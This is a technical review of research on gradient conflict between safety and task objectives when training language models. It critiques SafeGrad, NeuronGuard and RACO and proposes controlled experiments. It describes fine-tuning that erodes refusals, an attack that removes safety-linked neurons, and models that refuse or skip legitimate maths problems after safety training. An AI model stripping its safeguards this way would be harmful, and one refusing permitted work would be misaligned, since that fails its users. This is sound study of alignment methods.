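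If each objective has its own pairs, this effect disappears but noise becomes a bigger problem. Each gradient is the difference between two answers' gradients, so what the answers share cancels out and the differences between individual pairs remain. Rao and Rachuri's single-pair preference gradients, described earlier, were almost entirely noise. Chen and colleagues warn that gradient directions are particularly noisy in preference alignment, which they attribute to the huge number of parameters.

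In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the gradient raises or lowers the probability of each according to its reward. A single reward often covers hundreds of words, so the gradient is a noisy indication of which words affected the reward. Wei and colleagues found that this kind of noise grew with the number of actions in their control tasks. The supervised cosines below may therefore differ considerably from those measured during preference training or reinforcement learning, even for the same two objectives.

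### Cosines during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tracked the cosine at each step while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. They describe a strong negative cosine between the safety gradient and the gradient from harmful answers. For maths and code, they call the cosines mostly negative but also say they oscillate around zero. The paper plots the values without giving averages in the text, so it is hard to tell how far below zero they typically are.

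Yi and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples and measured the cosine between the gradients of the user's task and the safety objective. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three-quarters and −0.16 when all were harmful. The cosine would be expected to fall as the harmful share rises, but the sizes are hard to interpret. The batches had only ten examples, so minibatch noise could have shrunk the cosines greatly. The paper doesn't report the cosine between batches from the same task, which would help show by how much.

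The sign of the cosine would also have been a poor warning. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, fine-tuning without any defence produced unsafe replies to 34.9% of harmful requests. The rate rose to 51.0% when 10% were harmful and 53.8% when 25% were. If the cosine changed steadily between the measured points, it was about +0.01 at 5% and −0.01 at 10%, so it was practically zero when most of the damage had already occurred.

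Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative cosines on harmless data, but Yi and colleagues found a slightly positive one. The tasks may explain the difference, since maths and code need long answers, while Yi and colleagues' default task is to label the sentiment of film reviews.

### Negative cosines caused by drift

A negative cosine during fine-tuning may also have a simpler cause. A model that already refuses reliably is close to a minimum of the refusal loss, where the safety gradient is nearly zero. A step for another task then moves the parameters by −η g_task, and the safety gradient becomes approximately:

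new safety gradient ≈ −η H_safety g_task

The dot product of this new gradient with g_task is −η(g_task · H_safety g_task), where H_safety is the curvature (Hessian) of the refusal loss. The dot product is negative whenever the refusal loss curves upwards along the step. If the next batch produces a similar task gradient, that gradient will appear to conflict with safety.

The two-parameter example shows the effect. Suppose training starts at B's minimum, (1, −1), and takes a step for any third task with a loss of the same form. B's gradient then points in the direction of the step, and the third task's gradient points the opposite way, because a gradient step goes against the gradient. The cosine between them is therefore −1, whatever the direction of the step.

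This negative cosine correctly indicates that further movement will raise B's loss. But the cosine would also be negative for any other skill the model had already mastered, such as naming the capital of France. Comparing refusals with an unrelated skill of that sort would show whether maths data conflicts with refusals in particular or merely moves the model's parameters away from where they were.

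Drift could explain part of the difference between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of Cai and colleagues, who measured their gradients before any further training. Cai and colleagues report a conflict value of (1 − cosine)/2 for each attention head. Their group averages correspond to a mean cosine of about +0.04 in Llama, +0.02 in Qwen and +0.05 in Mistral. The choice of data could also explain some of the difference, because their utility data was general-knowledge questions rather than maths or code.

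### Few directions for refusals

Zhang and colleagues also found that safety gradients are concentrated in fewer directions than maths or code gradients. They split each weight matrix's gradient into perpendicular directions and calculated how much of its squared length the strongest ones accounted for. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient, compared with 45% of the maths gradient and 35% of the code gradient. The safety figures were 88% in Mistral and 90% in Qwen.

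They take this to mean that safety depends on a small part of the parameter space that other tasks can easily disturb. But much of the difference could come from the text itself. Each word in a training example adds at most one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, and similar words in similar contexts add similar directions. Refusals tend to be short and repetitive, whereas maths solutions and database queries are more varied. A fairer comparison would be a harmless task with equally uniform answers, such as replying "positive" or "negative" to film reviews. If its gradient were just as concentrated, that would suggest the concentration comes more from stock phrases than from anything specific to safety.

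### Conflict in individual attention heads

A language model's layers contain many attention heads, units that determine which earlier words the model draws on when it processes the current one. Cai and colleagues measured conflict separately in each head, using only its query matrix, one of the weight matrices that control this choice. They then switched off each head in turn to see how much the model's general knowledge and refusals depended on it. Their conflict score multiplies the two measurements:

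score = (1 − cosine)/2 × sensitivity

A head's sensitivity is high if the head matters more for general knowledge than for refusals. They ranked the heads by sensitivity, divided them into four equal groups, and trained the model on 10,000 safety examples, updating one group at a time. The table gives average scores on general tests before the slash and on safety tests after it. Higher is better for both.

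| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| A random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with the highest scores | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Quarter with the lowest scores | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training only the low-conflict heads preserved general ability best in all three models, but most of the improvement over training every head came from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads preserved 21 points more than training all of them, and choosing the low-conflict quarter added another 3.5. Without the random quarter as a control, the conflict score would have looked several times more useful than it was.

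The gradient cosine alone did about as well as the full score at picking the safest quarter of heads to train. Training the quarter with the highest cosines gave general scores of 60.5 in Llama, 73.8 in Qwen and 33.1 in Mistral, 2 to 3 points higher than training a random quarter. This is the best evidence in these studies that a gradient cosine can guide a practical choice about alignment training.

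Cai and colleagues' own results count against their conclusion that the loss of general ability comes mainly from a small group of high-conflict heads. When they trained three-quarters of the heads at a time in Llama, leaving the highest-conflict quarter untouched gave a general score of 56.0, while leaving the lowest-conflict quarter untouched gave 57.8. If the high-conflict heads caused most of the damage, sparing them should have helped much more than sparing the others. In Qwen, the two middle groups did slightly worse than the highest-conflict group.

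Gradient conflict itself is not confined to a few heads either. When Llama's heads were ranked by cosine alone and divided into four groups, the groups' average cosines were −0.26, −0.04, +0.10 and +0.34, so roughly half the heads had conflicting gradients. Conflict looks sparse in some maps because they show the combined score, which is high only where conflict and sensitivity are both high.

The results also depend on the examples used for the diagnosis. When Cai and colleagues ranked the heads with 100 general-knowledge questions instead of 500, training the highest-conflict quarter of Qwen's heads gave a general score of 73.9, compared with 54.8. Nearly all the difference came from two maths tests. On one, a set of school problems, accuracy was 86.8% with the 100-question ranking and 36.2% with the 500-question ranking. In the paper's sample answers, a model with all its heads trained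 skipped its working on such problems or refused to answer them. If this behaviour can disappear in one training run and remain in another, three random seeds are too few to rank groups of heads reliably. When the researchers used 100 school maths problems for the diagnosis, the lowest-conflict quarter was no longer the best one to train in either Llama or Qwen.

### Correction by projection

SafeGrad, a method from Yi and colleagues, corrects the gradient of the user's task when its cosine with the safety gradient is negative. It applies PCGrad's projection to the task gradient only, then adds the safety gradient with a weight ρ. On Gemma-3-4B, this cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 49.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy on the user's task fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. The results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

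These are large improvements, but they don't show that the cosine predicted the harm. Rearranging SafeGrad's update makes the problem clear:

projected g_task + ρ g_safety = g_task + (ρ + s) g_safety

s = −(g_task · g_safety) / |g_safety|²

The correction is therefore the same as giving safety a larger weight whenever the gradients conflict. At a cosine of −0.05, s is only 0.05 if the gradients have equal length, but it is 1 if the task gradient is 20 times as long as the safety gradient. Such a correction should protect safety whether or not the size of the cosine predicts the eventual damage.

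In the two-parameter example, let A be the user's task and B the safety objective. At (0.5, 0), s is 0.6, so the update equals a step on loss A plus 1.6 times loss B. As training continues, s grows and the parameters approach (1, −1), where training on B alone would lead. Loss B ends at 0.5 and loss A at 2.5, whereas plain joint training gives each a loss of 1.0. SafeGrad can resolve the conflict entirely in favour of safety with little damage to the user's task because most of the conflict comes from harmful examples, which the task doesn't need.

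The obvious control for SafeGrad's projection is ordinary joint training with a well-tuned safety weight. SafeGrad's closest baseline mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples, so safety has about a tenth of the task's weight, whereas SafeGrad weights the two equally before any projection. When a fifth of the user's examples were harmful, the baseline gave unsafe replies 32.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with the same kind of refusal loss. The tenfold difference in weight could explain much of that gap. Switching SafeGrad to the KL loss reduced the rate to 4.4%. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, but always with projection, so that test doesn't separate the effect of the weight from that of the projection.

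Cai and colleagues' results with PCGrad raise a similar doubt. They used 500 MMLU questions to compute the utility gradient for the projection, which in effect trains the model on those questions whenever the gradients conflict. Mistral's MMLU accuracy rose from 47.0% to 53.1% after safety training. Removing conflict might prevent a fall, but a rise of 6 points looks more like the result of training on MMLU questions. The safety score also rose by only 8.8 points, compared with 22.9 without the projection. Mixing the same questions into ordinary training would show how much the projection itself contributes.

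### A random choice of gradient

Gao and colleagues found that the two gradients had a negative dot product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps on Llama, but they did not report the exact fraction. When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard projects only one of them, chosen at random. They tested three versions of NeuronGuard on a binary classification task and measured how often an attack that removes safety-linked neurons succeeded.

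| Version | Task accuracy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 59% | 80% |
| Both gradients projected | 66% | 22% |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 92% | 4% |

This is weaker evidence that conflict caused the harm than it first appears. For any given pair of gradients, the average update in the random version lies exactly halfway between the other two. It adds the extra safety weight half the time and the corresponding extra task weight the other half, while projecting both gradients adds both in full. If removing conflict were what mattered, the random version's accuracy should fall between the others, at perhaps 60% to 65%, but it was 92%.

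Gao and colleagues say that projecting both gradients would shrink the update unnecessarily. This is true if one gradient is much longer than the other, but if they are equally long, projecting both makes the combined step longer. The version without projection did badly on both objectives, with an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. This looks more like failed training than a trade-off, and a lower learning rate might have fixed it. Gao and colleagues tried halving and doubling the safety weight with projection, but the comparison above doesn't include a retuned version without it.

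### Removing the directions of refusal

Zhang and colleagues' method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes more of the task gradient than an ordinary projection does. When the overall dot product of the task and safety gradients is negative, the method removes the task gradient's components along the ten or so strongest directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, including any components that would have supported refusal.

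| Training data for Llama | Harmful requests answered after ordinary fine-tuning | After safety-preserving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Maths | 7.6% | 0% |
| Code | 28.5% | 0% |

Llama answered 1.5% of these requests before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the maths task was 84.7% with the method and 84.9% without it. After fine-tuning on maths data, Mistral answered 29.4% of the requests without the method and 1.8% with it, far below the 23.6% it answered before fine-tuning. Removing harmful components should stop safety from getting worse, but would not by itself improve it this much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the steps on which the two gradients agree. They may be right, but ordinary fine-tuning includes the same steps and made Mistral less safe.

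They vary the number of deleted safety directions from 0 to 1,000 and find that ten are enough, but they don't test ten random directions. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, ten random directions would contain about 0.24% of the squared length of an unrelated gradient, so deleting them would probably do very little. That control would confirm that the safety directions matter. Testing whether a negative cosine is a good signal for when to protect them would require running the same projection at every step, or at randomly chosen steps, regardless of the cosine. If that worked equally well, the cosine trigger would be unnecessary.

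Zhang and colleagues also argue that no fixed loss weight suits every task, because the best range for maths barely overlaps with the best range for some other tasks. This is a fair objection to using one weight for every task, but not to tuning it for each one. Their description of the test is also confusing, because the equation applies the weight α to the safety loss, yet they report that raising α made the model less safe.

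### Clipped corrections for preference losses

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, adds a correction to a weighted sum of preference gradients. The user sets the weights. The correction is a mixture of the gradients, chosen to most help the objective making the least progress. RACO then clips the mixture so that no objective's coefficient exceeds its original weight. For example, if the user weights two objectives at 0.8 and 0.2 and the mixture's coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2. This raises the first objective's share of the correction from 30% to 60%.

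Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks, with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Their convergence theorem shows that any point where the method settles is also a stationary point of the plain weighted loss, so it is doubtful that the improvement comes from removing conflict. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, that point is (1, 0), the same compromise that ordinary joint training reaches. In a large model with many stationary points, the correction could lead to a better one or get there faster, but it doesn't remove the compromise.

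### Tests against the final harm

To show that a cosine predicts harm, a study would have to measure it for many combinations of objectives and compare it with how much safety or ability the model lost in each case. Zhang and colleagues report outcomes for three kinds of data in three models, and code damaged safety more than maths did in all three, but they give no average cosines. Yi and colleagues give five cosines, but their main results include a matching outcome for only one of them, at a harmful share of 25%. Gao and colleagues measured outcomes for four tasks but show cosines for only one.

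Cai and colleagues come closest. For each model, they compared the average conflict in four groups of heads with the general ability lost per point of safety gained. For the cosine part alone, the correlation was 0.96 in Llama, 0.62 in Qwen and 0.77 in Mistral. For the loss on MMLU alone, the correlations were −0.13, 0.52 and 0.67. Each correlation uses only four points, and only one of these six is statistically significant. The full score had higher correlations, from 0.73 to 1.00, but its sensitivity part already measures how much general-knowledge accuracy changes when a head is switched off. The comparison also covers different heads but only one pair of objectives, so it can't show which alignment objectives will harm each other.

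None of the four studies reports a lookahead score, although one would be easy to add to SafeGrad and NeuronGuard, which already compute both gradients at every step. The score would be most useful for a model that starts near a minimum of the refusal loss, where the first-order effect is close to zero and curvature causes most of the early damage.

The studies also lack a transfer matrix for alignment objectives. They all compare refusals with task skill or general knowledge, and none treats honesty or instruction-following as a separate objective. A matrix for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and instruction-following would need four runs on single objectives and six on pairs, or 30 runs with three seeds each. Zhang and colleagues report 1.26 GPU-hours for ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and harmful data. At that rate, the whole matrix would take about 38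 GPU-hours, though preference training or reinforcement learning would take more. Choosing the held-out tests would be harder, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that only measures how often it refuses harmful requests.

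## Could any measure detect tension that persists after training?

Tension persists if performance on one objective is still worse at the end of training because the network was also trained on another. Zhang and colleagues tracked the cosines between safety and task gradients during fine-tuning. With two objectives, computing the cosine after training would not show how severe the remaining conflict is, because at that point the cosine is mathematically the same for a severe conflict as for a trivial one.

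### Why the cosine ends at −1

Joint training settles where the gradient of the combined loss is zero. If the objectives have weights w_A and w_B, then at that point:

w_A g_A + w_B g_B = 0

Each gradient is therefore a negative multiple of the other. Unless both are zero, their cosine is exactly −1, regardless of the size of the conflict.

In the two-parameter example, the cosine falls from 0 at the start to −0.6 halfway and −1 at (1, 0). If B's minimum were at y = 0.98 instead of y = −1, it would be very close to A's. Joint training would then end at (1, 0.99), where each loss is only 0.00005 above its minimum, but the cosine would still be −1.

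Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gave a method for finding a step that lowers several losses at once and proved that repeating such steps leads to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied the method to neural networks. They define a point as Pareto-stationary if some set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 makes the weighted task gradients on the shared parameters cancel, and each task's gradient on its own output layer is zero.

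To look for those weights, the method finds the shortest vector that any such mix of the gradients can produce. If the shortest mix isn't zero, a step against it lowers every loss. For two tasks the weight on A is:

weight on A = (g_B − g_A) · g_B / |g_B − g_A|², limited to the range 0 to 1

At (0.5, 0) in the example, this gives ½, and the shortest mix is (−0.5, 0). A step to the right therefore still helps both tasks, although the cosine between their gradients is already −0.6.

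Chen and colleagues measure convergence in preference training by the length of the shortest mix of the gradients. They prove that its smallest squared value over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. So if RACO, their method for resolving gradient conflict, runs to convergence on two objectives whose gradients don't vanish, those gradients also end with a cosine of −1.

Training may also settle at a stationary point when another solution would be better for both objectives. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that when losses are not convex, Pareto-stationary points can lie off the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. Suppose two losses, A and B, share a perfect minimum at θ = 10, but A also has a local minimum at 1 and B has one at −1. Training that starts near zero can get stuck between these local minima, where the cosine between the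 gradients is −1, even though the objectives are compatible.

*GRAIN* (2026) studies groups of training examples whose gradients cancel, which it identifies by a small combined gradient and a negative cosine between groups. It reports that the same model on the same data can train normally or show chronic cancellation, depending only on its initial parameters. A cosine of −1 in one run is therefore weak evidence about the objectives themselves.

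### More objectives, early stopping and reference models

With three or more objectives, the cosine between one gradient and the weighted sum of the others is still −1, but the cosine between two individual gradients can be higher. If K weighted gradients have equal length and sum to zero, their pairwise cosines average −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three objectives and −0.33 for four. If the lengths differ, at least one pair must still have a cosine at or below that value, because the K − 1 other gradients must together cancel the longest one and none of them is longer than it.

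*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) relies on the fact that task gradients are linearly dependent at a Pareto-stationary point. This dependence alone does not indicate conflict, because two identical tasks also have linearly dependent gradients.

The limit on pairwise cosines casts doubt on a result from *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for finding the highlights of a video. Its model trains on three losses, whose gradient cosines started below zero and settled near zero, with or without a multi-task optimiser, and the paper concludes that gradient conflict is negligible. But if three non-zero gradients had cancelled, at least one pair would have had a cosine of −0.5 or lower. Cosines near zero could mean that the losses don't conflict, that training stopped before the gradients cancelled, or that minibatch noise shrank the values.

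Early stopping matters for language models too, since developers often train for a fixed number of steps. In the two-parameter example, let s be the distance both objectives still have to travel along x, and let c be each objective's distance from its preferred y. Then:

cosine = (s² − c²) / (s² + c²)

If training stops at x = 0.9, s is 0.1. The cosine is −0.98 in the original example, where c is 1, and +0.98 in the mild version, where c is 0.01. These values differ only because the cosine depends on the size of the conflict relative to the amount of unfinished training. With more steps, both cosines reach −1.

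A penalty for departing from a reference model, which is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, acts as a third objective. Adding x² + y² to the sum of the losses penalises distance from (0, 0), so training ends at (0.5, 0), where the cosine between the gradients of A and B is −0.6. Tripling the penalty moves the end point to (0.25, 0) and the cosine to −0.28, although the conflict between A and B is unchanged. Direct preference optimisation builds the reference model into each objective's loss instead of adding a separate term, so with two objectives the cosine still ends at −1.

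### Estimating what an objective gives up

The size of the remaining gradient does carry information about the tension, provided that we also know how sharply the loss curves. Near the end point, A's loss is approximately a quadratic function of the parameters. Minimising that quadratic predicts how much further A's loss could fall if A no longer had to share the network:

estimated loss given up by A = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

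Here g is A's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. With one parameter, the formula is the squared slope divided by twice the curvature. At (1, 0) the slope along y is −1 and the curvature is 1, so the estimate is 0.5. This equals the difference between A's joint loss of 1.0 and its solo loss of 0.5.

| Point | Gradient cosine | Length of shortest mix | Estimated loss given up by A | Lookahead affinity of A on B |
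|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.007 |
| Halfway, (0.5, 0) | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.072 |
| End, (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.105 |
| End of the mild version, (1, 0.99) | −1 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.00002 |
| End if B is a copy of A, (1, 1) | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate separates the severe conflict from the mild one by a factor of 10,000, but it's only useful near the end of training. At the start it is 1.0 because it includes progress along x that joint training will make anyway.

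Gradient length alone isn't enough, because the loss it implies depends on the curvature. A slope of 1 implies a loss of 5 if the curvature is 0.1 and 0.05 if the curvature is 10. Lookahead affinity also shrinks when the tension is small, so it indicates tension better than the cosine does. But it is not in the right units, and its value depends on the learning rate. At (1, 0), the affinity is about −0.105 with a learning rate of 0.1 and −0.010 with a learning rate of 0.01.

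The difference between each objective's loss after joint training and the loss it reaches when trained alone is an informative measure of the tension that remains. The slope of the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest loss B can reach for each value of A's loss, is not. Where training settles, that slope is −w_A/w_B, so it reflects only the chosen weights. With both weights at 1, it is −1 in both the severe and the mild version, and cutting B's weight to 0.1 changes it to −10.

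The curvature formula comes from Newton's method, a standard minimisation method. Li (2026), in *Lecture 14*, proves that it gives the gap to the minimum of the local quadratic model, which equals the true gap when the loss is quadratic. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University suggest treating it as an approximate upper bound on the gap to the optimum, but Li warns that it gives no guarantee about that gap without further assumptions. For a neural network, solo training from the start might also reach a lower minimum than the one nearest the joint model.

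### Curvature in large models

The matrix H for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 quintillion entries, too many to store. But a program can compute the product of H and a vector with only two gradient calculations. It shifts the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the vector, computes the gradient at each position, and divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the positions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) does this for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. One product on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 9.4 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

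The inverse is harder to compute. An iterative solver can find H⁻¹g from repeated products, but it often needs thousands of steps, according to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025). A thousand products at 9.4 seconds each take 2.6 hours on those eight GPUs. Low-precision arithmetic is another difficulty. Granziol and Juarev expect errors of about 0.01 in bfloat16, a number format common in model training, compared with 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic. The inverse magnifies errors most in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

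The formula also requires positive curvature in every direction, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which drops the part of H that comes from the network's own non-linearity and whose curvature is never negative. Hong and colleagues explain that the dropped part becomes negligible when the model's predictions are nearly optimal on every training example. When an objective is under tension, its predictions are not optimal, so the substitution may be least accurate when there is tension to detect.

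Engineers also add a constant to the curvature, called damping, to keep nearly flat directions from dominating the estimate. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.45, and damping of 1 halves it. Minibatch noise raises the estimate because the formula squares the gradient. If the noise has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, the estimate averages 5 instead of 0.5. Computing the two copies of g from separate batches removes this bias.

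Most of the evidence on approximations that need less computation comes from influence functions, which use the same inverse to estimate how removing a training example would change a model's output. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a common shortcut that treats each layer separately, adds damping and approximates the curvature within the layer. But Granziol and Juarev found that ignoring curvature between layers could produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated, even in medium-sized language models. Hong and colleagues found that better curvature approximations consistently gave better influence estimates, though only in small networks that classified 1,797 images of digits.

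*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) adds that fitting a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature takes a lot of compute upfront, and more for larger models. This is worthwhile only when the fit is reused for many influence scores, but a tension estimate needs just one score per objective. The fitted curvature also depends on the data used to fit it, so each objective would need a separate fit.

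The curvature estimate is feasible but rarely worth computing. Each product takes two gradient calculations, so a solve with 1,000 products takes about as much computation as 2,000 training steps on batches of the same size. An engineer could instead use those steps to train the joint model on A alone and record how far A's loss falls. In the two-parameter example, twenty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 close more than 98% of the 0.5 gap between A's loss in the joint model and its minimum. This approach requires no inverse or assumption about curvature, and the engineer can score the result on held-out data.

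### When tension leaves no gradient

A large network can often fit all of its training data, and the gradients of both objectives then vanish. At that point, the cosine between them is undefined or pure noise, and the curvature and lookahead scores are zero. The objectives may still conflict on inputs that were not in the training data. For example, a model could perfectly fit helpfulness data that includes chemistry homework and harmlessness data that includes requests for explosives, but neither dataset determines how it should answer a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

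Harm can also persist when the fit is nearly perfect, as it did with the shuffled labels in Mueller and colleagues' clothing-image experiment. The shape of the loss didn't reveal that harm either, because training with either the harmful or the helpful partner led to flatter regions than solo training did.

A network can also fit two conflicting objectives by responding differently to their prompts. In the two-parameter example, let y = u + vc, where u and v are parameters and c describes the prompt. Suppose c is 1 for all of A's training prompts and −1 for all of B's. With x = 1, u = 0 and v = 1, y takes each objective's preferred value on that objective's prompts, so both losses reach 0.5 and both gradients vanish. But for a prompt halfway between the two kinds, c and y are both 0, and each loss is 1.0, the same compromise as before.

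This separation resolves the tension if users' prompts are as distinct as the training prompts. Otherwise the tension returns on ambiguous prompts. Computing the two losses on prompts with c = 0 would reveal it, since the gradients there are opposed and the curvature estimate along u is 0.5. The gradient measures can therefore detect the conflict only if the engineer already knows where the objectives clash.

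The loss can also be a poor proxy for the intended objective. If an honesty reward mostly favours a confident tone, its gradient may point in the same direction as the gradient of a helpfulness reward, even when an honest model would have to admit that it can't help. No measure computed from those two losses can detect the conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

### When conflict does no harm

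Near the end of training, noise can dominate small gradients, so about half of the measured cosines may be negative even if the objectives are unrelated. By the stationarity argument, even a trivial conflict ends with a cosine of −1, and larger batches can't remove this false positive.

Even a large gradient doesn't mean that joint training hurt a task on new data. In the earlier variation where B has a weight of 0.25 and keeps A from overfitting, joint training ends at (1, 0.6). A's slope on the training data is −0.4, so the curvature formula correctly estimates that joint training raised A's training loss by 0.08. On held-out data, however, A's loss is 0.08 lower than if A had been trained alone.

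Royer and colleagues found that the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine similarity tracked performance poorly throughout training, so how often gradients conflict is no better a guide than how strongly they conflict.

### A test with planted tension

Nobody has shown that any of these measures detects tension between alignment objectives that persists after training. A convincing test would need models in which the size of the tension is known beforehand. In one simple design, objective A trains the model to make the last sentence of every answer a summary. Objective B uses the same prompts but, on a chosen share f of them, trains the model to end with a question to the user instead.

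When the prompts don't indicate which objective applies, a model trained with equal weights on both does best by writing each ending half the time. On the conflicting prompts, each objective's loss for the choice of ending is then ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with nearly zero when the model is trained on that objective alone. Averaged over all prompts, the loss therefore rises by 0.69f, where f is the fraction of prompts that conflict, or by about 0.07 if f is 10%. In a matched control, the target ending for B is a summary on every prompt, and the number and length of the examples stay the same.

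Four sets of models would cover the main ways to fail:

1. Open conflict on 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of prompts, plus a control.
2. The same conflicts, but with a tag in each prompt that names the objective, so the model can separate them.
3. Conflict only outside the training data. A wants a summary after legal questions and B wants a closing question after medical ones, and no training prompt is both. This set also has a control.
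4. Harmless conflict. A tenth of A's examples have the wrong ending and B supplies the right one, so the gradients oppose each other but B improves A's held-out results. A control completes the set.

One team would train the models and hide which is which. A second team would compute every measure with code fixed in advance and commit to a predicted loss for each model. The second team should also count the prompts on which the two objectives' examples disagree. This baseline needs no gradients, and it might beat all the other measures in the first set.

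The first team would then continue training three copies of each model: one with the objectives unchanged, one with B at half weight, and one without B. It would score A's preferred ending on held-out prompts where the objectives clash. The unchanged copy shows how much A gains from extra training alone, and any further gain in the copy without B is persisting tension. The half-weight copy tests the size of the effect, and in the first set its loss for A on conflicting prompts should fall from 0.69 to 0.41. The team would also need to train the original model on A alone, because Mueller and colleagues found that differences in generalisation appear early in training, and removing B later may not undo them.

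In theory, the cosine in the first set should approach −1 at every level of conflict, while the curvature estimate and the continued training should track the size of the conflict. In the second and third sets, every measure taken on training prompts should be close to zero. These predictions assume exact gradients and converged training, so real models may deviate from them. Success with sentence endings also wouldn't show that the measures work for honesty and helpfulness, which conflict in less uniform ways.

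### Cost and access

With five random seeds, this design needs 70 joint models, 20 solo runs and 210 short continuations. Training takes about 170 GPU-hours, assuming 1.26 GPU-hours per run, as in the previous section for an 8-billion-parameter model, and continuations a fifth as long as a full run. Reinforcement learning would take more. A curvature solve for A in every joint model, with 1,000 products per solve, would add about 360 GPU-hours if the time per product scales with model size.

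A university group could afford this test and could run all of it on a model with public weights, because it would write the objectives and data itself. But computing gradients for a deployed assistant requires its weights, the exact losses used to train it (including any reward models) and a sample of the training data for each objective. The developer has all of these. Outside researchers have none of them for a closed model, and for most open-weight models they have the weights but not the full preference data or reward models.

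### Evidence from value trade-offs

Outsiders can still study models' behaviour. The largest such study is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. One request asks the model to guarantee to a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests.

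For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed every response on the scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models, using the larger of the results for the two values. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

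They also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged compliance by majority vote, although o3 was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. The researchers attribute many such failures to contradictions in the specification. For example, refusing a risky request can violate the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it can violate the safety rules.

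The increase from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence of contradictions than it seems, because the share of requests on which at least one model failed also rose, from 23.9% to 82.1%. Among those requests, all five models failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% in the high-disagreement sample, a difference that could easily be chance. Disagreement therefore mainly predicted that the judges would object to at least one response. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

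Disagreement between models has its own false negatives and false positives. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers consider a violation of the specification's rule to present any perspective. Because the models agreed, a search for disagreement would have missed this case. When asked for home-made weapons for self-defence, all the models complied with the specification by refusing, but they scored as disagreeing because only some suggested safer alternatives.

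A difficult choice between two values also doesn't establish that joint training caused a loss. A model trained on only one of the values would still have to answer the request, and models can differ because of their data or their developers' preferences. The stress test does provide many prompts on which objectives clash, including many that training may never have sampled. A developer could use them to compute the gradient measures, or to score a model before and after continued training without one objective. If the model's score on the other objective improves, and the score of a copy that continues training on both doesn't, the two objectives were still in tension when the original training ended.
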